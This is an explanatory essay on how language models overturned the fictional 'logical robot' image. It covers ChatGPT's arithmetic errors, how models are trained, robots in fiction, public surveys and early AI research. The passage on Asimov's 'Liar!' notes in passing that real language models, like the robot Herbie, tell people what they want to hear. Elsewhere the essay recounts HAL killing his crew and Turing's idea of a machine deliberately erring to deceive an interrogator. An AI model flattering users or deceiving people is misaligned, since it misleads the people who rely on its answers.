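# How language models inverted the science-fiction image of the cold logical robot

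## What the inversion claim says

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. People also use the term for the chat systems that companies build from such networks. OpenAI released the best known of these, ChatGPT, in late November 2022, and it reportedly had over 100 million users within a few months (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023, *Language Models*). Fiction and early AI research had led people to expect that an intelligent machine would be logical, good with numbers and blind to emotion. That expectation is the logical-robot image. The inversion is the claim that language models turned out to be good with emotion and weak at logic and numbers.

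Both sides of the contrast appeared in public within three months of ChatGPT's release. On 16 February 2023 an office at Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its students about a shooting at Michigan State University in which three students had died. The message focused on respect, inclusion and taking care of one another. *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023), in the student newspaper The Vanderbilt Hustler, reported that a note at the bottom credited ChatGPT. The note was in small print, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). The email wrongly referred to several "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been one, and apart from a single mention of Peabody it could have come from any college. But the students who complained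 to the Hustler objected less to the wording than to the idea that the senders had left it to a machine. The office apologised the next day.

A month before that email, Stephen Wolfram (2023) published several of ChatGPT's mathematical mistakes in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*. When asked for 3 to the power 73, a 35-digit number, ChatGPT wrote a short, fluent essay containing the wrong answer. It also failed on the circumference of an ellipse and on a calculus exercise, where its explanation contained the sort of errors a confused student makes. Wolfram's company makes the calculation engine he wanted to connect to ChatGPT, and a few chosen examples cannot establish an error rate. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy in *Faith and Fate*. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4, OpenAI's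 stronger model, did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew longer.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, turned this contrast into a general rule. In *AI is not good software. It is pretty good people* (May 2023), he wrote that AI is best at "intensely human" tasks and bad at machine tasks, such as repeating a process consistently or doing maths without a calculator. Microsoft's online magazine WorkLab interviewed him for a podcast episode, *Wharton Professor Ethan Mollick on the Urgency of Getting in Front of AI* (29 June 2023). In a companion article, Microsoft paraphrased his view that generative AI is good at "writing, making art, analyzing interpersonal dynamics in a meeting" but struggles with "advanced math".

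The rule is memorable but a little too simple. Mollick's own list of human tasks includes coding, and few activities fit the image of the logical robot better than programming. "Advanced" also describes the weakness poorly, since the most striking failures were in arithmetic taught to schoolchildren. Still, the contrast remained common well into the following year. In July 2024 a New York Times article, published in Malaysia as The Star's *Why artificial intelligence often struggles with math* (2024), described the new AI as "more liberal arts major than numbers whiz" and as a sharp break with the history of computing.

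### Four claims in one

The inversion bundles together four claims, and each could be true or false whatever happens to the others:

1. People expected intelligent machines to be logical, numerate and blind to emotion.
2. Language models turned out to be socially fluent, meaning that they were skilled at producing conversation that suits the other person and the situation.
3. Language models were weak at arithmetic and planning.
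4. The mismatch teaches something about how to forecast the abilities of future AI.

Finding out what people expected of machines requires studying the history of fiction and research, because testing a chatbot can't settle it. If many novels and films feature warm, talkative machines, then the expectation that language models overturned was less general than the inversion claim assumes. Social fluency and arithmetic can be measured, but they need separate tests because a system could easily have both skills or neither.

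The lesson about forecasting is the hardest of the four to establish. Even a widespread and mistaken expectation is only one case. Earlier forecasters may also have been right about the machines they had in mind, which were programs that follow explicit rules, but wrong to expect such programs to be the first to hold a conversation. That mistake would not show that they had misjudged what is easy or hard for machines in general.

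The weakness at arithmetic and planning describes models from about 2020 to 2024 and no longer holds in that form. Models were already improving by the end of that period. A researcher told the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while OpenAI's next model, o1, had trouble mainly beyond nine digits. AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mollick warned in his May 2023 post that any understanding of these systems was temporary, and the models his rule described have since been replaced.

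The weakness also applies only to a language model working alone. By July 2024, The Star reported, ChatGPT had been passing large multiplications and divisions to a calculator program for more than a year. The education charity Khan Academy had recently made a similar change to its AI tutor, which showed pupils the words "doing maths" while the calculator ran. This works well for a pupil who wants the right answer, but the inversion still holds, because the calculator was needed only to make up for what the network could not do by itself.

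### How a language model produces text

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Here "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities and "grapes" a very low one. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Unless the system calls an outside program, it produces the answer to a multiplication problem in the same way as it produces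 the words of a condolence.

The probabilities come from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers; GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had about 175 billion of them. Engineers feed the network text from web pages, books and transcripts, hide the next token, and compare the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token:

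penalty = −ln(probability of the correct next token)

The penalty is about 1.61 if the model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.2, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and zero if it was certain. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out how to adjust each parameter to lower the penalty, and the cycle repeats over a vast amount of text. Serrano and colleagues note that the idea of automating next-word prediction goes back decades, and recent models are new largely in the size of their networks and text collections. Nobody writes in rules of grammar, good manners or long multiplication, and the network learns whatever it does of these because they help it predict text.

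After pre-training, a network simply continues text. It may well follow a question with more questions, since many web pages are lists of them. Post-training makes it behave like a partner in a conversation. Developers first train it on examples of dialogue and of properly followed instructions. Workers then choose the best of several replies to the same prompt, and further training makes replies of the preferred kind more probable. In a common version, a second network learns to predict the workers' choices and then scores far more replies than people could read. Mitchell points out that this stage also trains the system to be friendly and encouraging, and to refuse to provide dangerous information. Post-training can therefore work directly on the qualities that the logical-robot image leaves out. Developers can also replace human ratings with automatic checks of the answers, which did much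 to restore mathematical strength.

Chain of thought means the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. A model asked for 47 × 36 can first write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282. It then only has to add the two results, rather than produce the whole answer at once, because the lines it has written become part of the text from which it predicts the next. Dziri and colleagues found that, with the models of 2023, worked steps in the prompt raised scores, but the gain shrank to nothing as problems became more complex. Developers later built reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through long chains of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant gains over the preceding year to techniques that use more computing power on intermediate steps.

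### Capability profiles

A capability profile is the pattern of what a system does well and badly across different kinds of task. People's profiles are fairly smooth. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can nearly always do long multiplication. Mitchell describes the profile of AI systems with the current term "jagged", because success on one problem is a poor guide to success on a similar one. OpenAI reported that a version of the model behind ChatGPT had scored in the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, yet GPT-4 got about four in ten three-digit multiplications wrong. Mitchell also cites researchers at Apple who added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis to be counted were smaller than average. The models did substantially worse, although the remarks didn't affect the answers.

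Language models are also uneven at the supposedly human tasks. In a later interview with Sana Labs, a software company, Mollick called AI terrible at long-form fiction because it writes in clichés, keeps to one kind of voice and is too nice to let anything bad happen in the plot. A model that can draft a tactful letter may still be unable to write a good novel, so "good at human things" is too broad, even as a description of models' strengths.

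Whether a score counts as strong or weak depends on the comparison. Getting 59% of three-digit multiplications right would be impressive for a person working in their head, poor for a person with pencil and paper, and unacceptable for a pocket calculator. People who picture a logical robot expect it to match the calculator at arithmetic but expect very little of its conversation. By those standards, the models of 2023 do look inverted. By ordinary human standards for both skills, they look more like a well-spoken person who is careless with figures, a combination that is familiar in people but unusual in computers.

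### Performance and inner states

The inversion claim is about what language models can do, not whether they feel anything. A model can be socially fluent without feeling sympathy. Mollick advises people to work with AI as they would with a person, but he wrote in 2023 that he did not think current models were close to being sentient. He said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* that users have to remember they are dealing with "a software process".

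Researchers still disagree about whether the models understand what they write, but this is a separate question, since people on either side can count the models' multiplication errors. Mitchell reports the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that a network which predicts text accurately must learn about people, including their hopes and motivations. She contrasts this with the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

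Good performance can also mislead people about the skill behind it. In an episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, Mitchell draws a warning from Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do mathematics by tapping out answers with his hoof. Controlled tests showed that he was responding to small movements his questioners made unknowingly, and that he stopped tapping when they relaxed. Audiences who saw only the correct answers thought he could count, when he was reading people.

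In the image of the logical robot, "blind to emotion" means both having no feelings and being unable to recognise or respond to the feelings of others. In the Peabody email, ChatGPT responded to people's feelings without having any of its own. Its words of comfort were serviceable, but one student, Samuel Lu, was offended that the sender had not taken the time to put "genuine thoughts and feelings into words".

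## The logical robot in fiction, and its exceptions

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a play about workers without feelings published in Prague in 1920. The manager of a robot factory tells a visitor that an engineer simplified the human body by leaving out whatever a labourer doesn't need. The robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. They can speak, write, do sums and recite an encyclopedia from memory, but they have no desires, fears or new ideas. They also don't feel pain. The managers regard this as a defect because the robots keep damaging themselves, so one of the factory's scientists is working on nerves that feel pain.

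Čapek's play R.U.R. already contains most of the logical-robot image, four decades before television took it up. But a scientist in the play secretly makes some of the robots more like people, and the robots rebel and kill every human but one. In the last scene, two robots have fallen in love, and each offers to die in place of the other.

### Computers that break on a contradiction

The logical robot's catchphrase, "does not compute," comes from American television of the 1960s. In the sitcom *My Living Doll* (1964), an android named Rhoda says it when she encounters contradictory information, usually about how people behave. The robot in *Lost in Space* (1965) made the phrase famous. The robot refuses to continue until someone gives it a more logical order, though over the series it also laughs, sings and plays the guitar.

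In three *Star Trek* episodes, machines break down when faced with a contradiction. In "The Return of the Archons" (1967), Captain Kirk persuades Landru, a computer that runs a whole society, that its rule harms the people it should protect, and it destroys itself. In "The Changeling" (1967), the space probe Nomad literally follows an order to destroy anything imperfect, until Kirk points out that it has mistaken him for its inventor and so is imperfect too. In "I, Mudd", Kirk tells the android Norman that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then says that he is lying, and Norman freezes trying to work out whether the statement is true. These machines reason quickly and strictly but can't ignore a contradiction as a person would, whereas real computers of the time usually just printed an error message.

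Lieutenant Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is the fullest version of the logical robot. He calculates instantly, forgets nothing and has no emotions. In "The Outrageous Okona" (1988) he takes lessons from a simulated comedian and still can't tell a joke. But he is far better with people than Rhoda or Norman. He holds a conversation well, notices when he has misunderstood someone, asks his colleagues to explain, and is a considerate friend.

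### Machines that flatter, worry and fall in love

Isaac Asimov published a story about a tactful robot more than twenty years before *My Living Doll*. In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault has made the robot Herbie telepathic. Asimov's First Law forbids robots to harm humans, and Herbie, who can see what people hope for, counts hurt feelings as harm. So he tells people what they want to hear, as real language models have also done. He falsely assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that the colleague she loves returns her feelings, and a mathematician that he will soon have the director's job. When Calvin finds out, she asks Herbie a question that will hurt her colleagues whether he answers it or not, and he breaks down. The ending resembles one of Kirk's victories, except that the cause of Herbie's breakdown is his sensitivity to people's feelings.

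HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is warmer than his reputation as a cold machine suggests. He runs the ship and plays chess, but he also makes small talk, compliments an astronaut's drawings and gently asks him whether he has doubts about the mission. HAL then predicts a fault in an antenna part, and the crew can find nothing wrong with it. He kills four of the five astronauts, and as the last one shuts him down, he says that he is afraid. Earlier in the film, a television reporter asks whether HAL has real emotions. The astronaut Dave Bowman replies that HAL acts as if he does, because his programmers wanted him to be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

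C-3PO, in *Star Wars* (1977), is an expert in translation and etiquette who claims fluency in over six million forms of communication. He is also fussy and easily frightened. He still resembles the logical robot in some ways, and in the 1980 sequel he announces the exact odds against surviving an asteroid field when nobody wants to hear them. Marvin, the robot in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began on BBC radio in 1978, has a vast intellect and is deeply depressed. In the novel he disables a police ship by explaining his bleak view of the universe to its computer, which then kills itself, much as computers in *Star Trek* break down when Kirk presents them with a paradox.

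Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), comes closest to a modern chatbot. She has no body, and she sorts her owner Theodore's email, jokes with him, comforts him over his failed marriage and becomes his girlfriend. Theodore writes tender letters on behalf of strangers for a living, roughly the job that the Peabody office gave to ChatGPT. Samantha also has the speed people expect of computers, and reads a whole book of baby names in two hundredths of a second to choose her own. Writers who gave a machine feelings generally let it keep its computing power. None of these machines is charming in conversation but bad at arithmetic, so the exceptions contradict only the emotional half of the logical-robot image.

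In Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), police hunt down replicants, or artificial people, who come to Earth. They identify replicants by testing their emotional responses. An examiner asks a suspect about upsetting scenes, such as a tortoise stranded on its back, while a device monitors the suspect's eye for an involuntary reaction. The police need the device because replicants can pass for human in conversation. Alan Turing had imagined a machine with similar skill in 1950, one that could discuss a sonnet.

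Ridley Scott based *Blade Runner* on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), in which the empathy test used to identify androids generally detects a real lack of empathy. One of Dick's androids calmly cuts the legs off a spider. Scott's replicants are harder to classify. Their designers gave them only four years to live, in case they developed emotions of their own. The test takes more than a hundred questions to identify the replicant Rachael, instead of the usual twenty or thirty, and the rebel leader Roy Batty saves the life of the man who came to kill him.

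### How common the image was

A few famous characters can't show which kind of machine was more common. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues came closest to a count in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022). With specialists from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, they chose 115 fictional AIs from works dated 1912 to 2019, nearly all Japanese or American. They scored each AI from 0 to 1 on traits such as friendliness, consciousness and command of language, then used a statistical procedure to sort the AIs into four groups by similarity.

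| Group | Number of AIs | Language | Consciousness | Friendliness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.56 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 | Skynet, from *Terminator* |
| Machine | 18 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.58 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

None of the four groups looks much like the logical robot. The largest, the human-like group, makes up 40% of the sample and appears in every decade. The machine group, with 18 AIs, is the only one that is bad with language on average, but its members are also bad at learning and at general tasks, so they are closer to simple automatic devices than to Data.

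That result is weaker than it seems. Osawa and colleagues did not score arithmetic, logic or the ability to understand emotion, and "friendliness" meant only how well disposed an AI was towards people. Data would probably have been placed in the human group with Astro Boy, because he speaks well, looks human and means no harm. The panel also aimed for variety, and where several AIs were alike it kept the original. This is a sensible way to map a genre, but it hides how common a cliché is, since a stock character that appears in fifty television episodes may count only once.

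Nobody seems to have coded fictional machines for both numerical skill and emotional understanding, so the share that were logical robots is unknown. The examples and the partial count suggest that the logical robot was one of several kinds of fictional machine. It was prominent on American television in the 1960s, but talkative and emotional machines appeared earlier and outlasted it.

### The machine as a foil

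The image lasted because it is useful to writers. A machine without feelings is a convenient foil for a human being, because the contrast brings out the human's qualities. Kirk can live with a contradiction that destroys Nomad. When Data asks why a joke is funny, his colleagues have to explain something that they and the audience normally take for granted. Such a foil has to lack whatever its author thinks makes people human. Čapek was writing about factory labour, so his robots lack everything that is useless at work.

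Emotional machines can serve the same purpose. Batty's mercy makes the humans who hunt him look cold, and Samantha's departure leaves Theodore to face what he wanted from her. Osawa and colleagues note that writers mostly treat human-type AIs as metaphors for people. They connect the robots of *R.U.R.* with slave labour and racial discrimination. In all these cases the story determines what the machine can do, so HAL has to talk well because the plot requires him to argue with two astronauts.

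### Whether to read fiction as a forecast

Isabella Hermann, who then coordinated a research group on AI and responsibility at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences, accepts that science fiction draws on real technology. But she argues in *Terminator won't save us*, an essay for the Berlin internet and society institute HIIG, that films use this technology to tell stories about us. These stories express an old wish to create a being like ourselves and the fear that it will dominate us, as in *Frankenstein* and the Jewish legend of the Golem. The humanoid robot can also represent people whom society pushes aside. Hermann argues that fictional AI has to become "almighty, magical or mystical" for such stories to work. Real AI is a technical tool, and she thinks the films distract from its problems, such as police software that learns from records of past discrimination.

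Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, makes a similar case against reading fiction literally, and adds that AI scientists have also influenced fiction. In her account, they had convinced Stanley Kubrick of their own story about the future by the time he made *2001*.

If Hermann is right, the inversion is less significant, because the writers of *Star Trek* were not predicting what would be difficult for computers and so language models did not refute them. For the same reason, *Her* doesn't get credit for foresight just because chatbots turned out to be good company. Hermann's picture of real AI is now dated, however. She lists translation, logistics, cancer detection and recruitment as uses, but nothing like the conversational machines that fiction had been describing for decades.

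The usual reply is that stories shape expectations whether or not their authors meant them as predictions. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, describes the view that fictional AI belongs to a larger body of narratives that influence research, public acceptance and political decisions. Some evidence supports this view. iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took its name from Asimov's *I, Robot*. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on public perception and mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. According to *Great Expectations?*, few people have ever met a social robot, so they probably get their ideas from the media.

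Those are informed opinions, and the measured effects are smaller. *Optimus Primed* compared the robot characters people could recall with their ideas of what robots are and how they work, and found little connection. Sympathy for fictional robots did seem to affect how people judged a real one.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) examined the link between entertainment and beliefs about AI. It used a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas that matched census figures for age, education and gender. Whether people got their information from entertainment or the news made little difference. Those who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. Whether people found the portrayals realistic mattered more, and those who did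 had about four times the odds of imagining an affectionate relationship with an AI. But because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether the portrayals persuaded people that a machine could be a companion or whether people who already thought so found the portrayals more believable.

### What the public expected of machine minds

The American survey also recorded what people thought AI could do, two and a half years before ChatGPT. Respondents could tick as many abilities as they liked. Of the 1,222 respondents, 624 ticked "think logically and solve problems", which tied with "replace human jobs" as the most common answer. "Replicate human interaction" got 509 ticks, "develop relationships with humans" 249 and "feel emotion" only 87. So about half accepted the logical part of the image, and not many fewer thought AI could imitate human company. The list had no item for recognising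 emotion in others or for arithmetic.

Nader and colleagues also asked how realistic the AI was in various films and series. Respondents were more likely to call it realistic in *Her* (54%) than in *Lost in Space* (39%) or *Star Trek* (37%). The everyday setting of *Her* may explain some of the difference, but the result still suggests that the public could imagine AI that wasn't purely logical. However, 57% said that they could not develop an emotional relationship with an AI or have affection for one.

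*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and weighted the answers to represent the population. When asked to describe AI to a friend, 622 respondents did so. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, while 42% mentioned computers that do things like learning or making decisions. Only 14 people brought up fiction, though people can absorb an idea from films without mentioning them.

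The researchers then presented eight possible futures. Of the respondents, 48% thought it likely that AI would make daily life easier, but only 18% thought it likely that AI would become "the perfect friend", always ready to listen. Cave and colleagues had written the perfect friend as a hopeful scenario and were surprised that it concerned 30% of people and excited only 11%. "Perfect" is a high standard, so some of those who didn't expect a perfect friend may still have expected machines to listen well.

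Psychologists have studied more generally what sort of mind people see in different beings. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 volunteers online. Participants compared 13 characters two at a time, among them a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Most surveys dealt with one of 18 mental capacities, such as planning or feeling pain. The answers fell along two dimensions: experience, the capacity to feel and sense, and agency, the capacity to plan and act. According to a summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), people placed Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman.

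A robot with a fair amount of agency and almost no experience only partly matches the logical robot. The survey's 18 capacities did not include logic or arithmetic, and "emotion recognition", defined as understanding how others are feeling, belonged mainly to agency, the dimension on which Kismet scored fairly well. Participants read a description, printed in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, which introduced Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and replies with its gaze, face and posture. The published scores don't give Kismet's rating for emotion recognition alone, but they are compatible with the public thinking that a robot might read feelings without having any, which is close to what language models turned out to do.

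*Mind the robot!* applied the same two dimensions to 24 characters, including well-known fictional robots. Participants rated the robots far below humans on both, but they also saw large differences between the robots' minds.

People may also prefer machines not to feel. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave 45 people, with an average age of 19, one of three descriptions of an imaginary supercomputer. On a 1-to-5 scale of unease, an ordinary but very powerful computer scored 1.22, one that could plan ahead and control itself scored 1.36, and one that felt hunger, fear and other emotions scored 3.27. Gray and Wegner suggest that such a machine unnerves people because it violates a deep assumption that machines don't feel. Their evidence for that assumption is mixed. When 28 other people rated how well various mental terms described humans and computers, the gap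 between the two was no wider for feeling than for planning.

The belief that machines have no feelings has survived the arrival of ChatGPT. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people in the United States to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, with each person rating half the list. On the capacity for pleasure and pain, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Even the highest-scoring AI, a robot dog called Jennie, scored far below an ant. Agency ratings were higher but still modest. The top system, Meta's Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored about as high as a chicken. These ratings can change, as in an earlier experiment cited by Ladak and colleagues, where people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts.

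## Why early AI research pointed to logic first

Early AI researchers had a practical reason to expect logical machines, largely independent of fiction. A conventional program follows rules that a person has written, so programmers can automate a task only when somebody can state exactly how to do it. People can explain how to add two numbers, check a proof or move a bishop, but not how they recognise a friend's face or hear that a colleague is upset. Programmers therefore automated arithmetic, proof and board games first. This is one source of Moravec's paradox, the later claim that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa.

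In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained how to program a digital computer by comparing it to a human computer, a person who does calculations from a book of rules and may not depart from it. To make a machine copy this person, a programmer asks how they do the job and translates the answer into a table of instructions. A typical instruction is to add the number stored in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. This might be coded as 6809430217, where 17 stands for the operation.

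The method fails when the person has no answer. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation. Drivers know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but that doesn't tell them what to do if a fault makes both appear together. Some of his opponents concluded that people can't be machines. Turing replied that people might have no complete set of rules they could consciously follow and still obey laws of behaviour, as any physical body does. So a machine might have a skill that nobody can put into words, but programmers would need a way to give it that skill without asking an expert to explain it.

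### Turing's imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Turing's sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. It then finds a checkmate in a simple chess position after 15 seconds. Turing doesn't say whether this witness is the person or the machine, but the answers fit the strategy he assumed would be best for a machine, which is to reply as a man naturally would.

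Turing expected arithmetic to expose a man pretending to be a machine at once, because the man would be slow and inaccurate. He thought a machine pretending to be a man would be exposed by its "deadly accuracy", so he proposed that it make deliberate mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator. He evidently shared the part of the logical-robot image in which machines are good at arithmetic. ChatGPT in 2023 frequently made multiplication errors, so it would not have needed to add deliberate ones.

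Alan Turing was not convinced by claims that machines could never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. He listed these claims under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities" and thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. English children, he wrote, may decide in the same way that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

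This explains why people held the belief but doesn't show that it was false. Turing also never explained how a machine might become kind or funny. He mentioned friendliness only in passing, suggesting that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries would make friendship with people harder.

Turing answered the claim that machines can't make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of error. A machine makes an "error of functioning" when a part fails, and an "error of conclusion" when it works as designed but prints something false. A machine that draws general conclusions from examples is bound to make errors of conclusion sometimes. A language model makes one when it gets a multiplication wrong, because the hardware calculates the network's probabilities correctly but the resulting text is false.

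Turing also doubted that people could write the whole program by hand. He estimated that sixty people working at his own pace, about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. He added that learnt processes never give completely certain results, so a taught machine could make mistakes that nobody had programmed into it.

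This part of the paper describes something much closer to language models than the passage on deadly accuracy does, but Turing was not committed to this approach. He said the child program might start with a complete system of logic built in. He also didn't know whether researchers should first teach a machine an abstract activity such as chess or teach it to understand and speak English, so he recommended trying both.

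### Jefferson's sonnet

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had set machines a harder test in his 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. Garrison, Morton and Norman's *Interactive Annotated World Bibliography* credits the lecture with prompting Turing's paper. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so.

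Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. We would then be equally unable to be sure that other people think, though we politely assume they do. He preferred to question the machine about its poem, as an examiner tests whether a student has merely learnt something by heart. In his imagined examination, the machine has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". It says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan and that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that people mean a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

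In the same lecture, Jefferson had called it "an easy contrivance" for a mechanism to "artificially signal" feelings such as pleasure or grief, but he thought it impossible for a machine to have them. Turing thought that answers as good as those in the examination would be far from easy to produce. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly.

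### How the Logic Theorist searched for proofs

The best-known programs of the next few years took the abstract route. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology developed the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Newell and Simon described it in a June 1956 RAND report, *The Logic Theory Machine*. The program used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a result, while most programs at the time used systematic procedures.

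In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave their program, the Logic Theorist, the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. They then had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order, using any theorems it had already proved. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each, though a few took between 15 and 45 minutes.

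The rules of logic say which steps are legal but not which are useful, and the number of legal sequences is enormous. The Logic Theorist reduced the search by working backwards from the theorem it had to prove. Newell and colleagues give the example of "p implies p", where the program already has two statements to work with:

- "p implies (p or p)", a theorem it has proved earlier
- "(p or p) implies p", an axiom

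The program first searches for a known statement that becomes "p implies p" when it substitutes one expression for another, and finds none. It then searches for a known statement of the form "A implies (p implies p)", which would leave only A to prove. It finds one, but A is just "p", which can't be proved because p may be false. Finally, it tries to build a chain. Since p implies (p or p), it only needs to show that (p or p) implies p. This is the axiom, so the proof is complete.

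The Logic Theorist also compared the overall form of statements, such as how many different variables they contained, and tried substitutions in only about a tenth of the theorems it knew. Newell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search would need hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. They concluded that it solved problems much as people do. The program also depended on earlier theorems as hints. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, took fifteen minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem, and failed with only the axioms.

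The Logic Theorist found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85, according to *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. The estimate of hundreds of years was less secure because it applied only to the exhaustive method that Newell and colleagues had thought of. The logician Hao Wang (1960) presented his own theorem prover as an advance on theirs. It used a systematic procedure suited to this branch of logic and proved all 52 theorems within minutes. Elementary logic was even easier for computers than the Logic Theorist had made it look, and it didn't require anything like human thought.

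Logic was also unusually well suited to programming. Whitehead and Russell had already written down the axioms and the rules of inference, so the programmers only had to work out how to choose among legal steps. But the achievement looked much larger at the time. In the *Allen Newell* chapter of This Could Be Important, her memoir of the field's early years, Pamela McCorduck recalls that the Logic Theorist and its successor, the General Problem Solver, seemed to confirm a belief as old as Aristotle, that reasoning was "the glory of human intelligence". Anyone who believed this could reasonably think the hardest part was done. Newell spent much of his later career on the limits and inflexibility of these programs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell*.

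### Simon and Newell's predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to management. He had written it with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They called a problem well structured if people could state it in numbers and solve it by a known procedure. They said that most important decisions were not well structured. For example, an executive who drafts a sick-leave policy is "searching for words, not numbers".

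Simon and Newell didn't expect computers to remain purely logical. They claimed that heuristic programs had already begun to solve ill-structured problems, and that any large, fast computer could now be programmed to show intuition and insight. But Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". He mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a program that played draughts fairly well, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music, and the Logic Theorist.

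He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", in the full wording quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

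The chess prediction came true about thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, with far more powerful hardware, as Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) points out. A good candidate for the second prediction came almost as late, in 1996, when a computer proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The music prediction is hard to judge because Simon didn't say which critics had to be persuaded. Psychologists borrowed a great deal from computing, but most of their theories in 1967 were not about programs, even under the prediction's looser wording.

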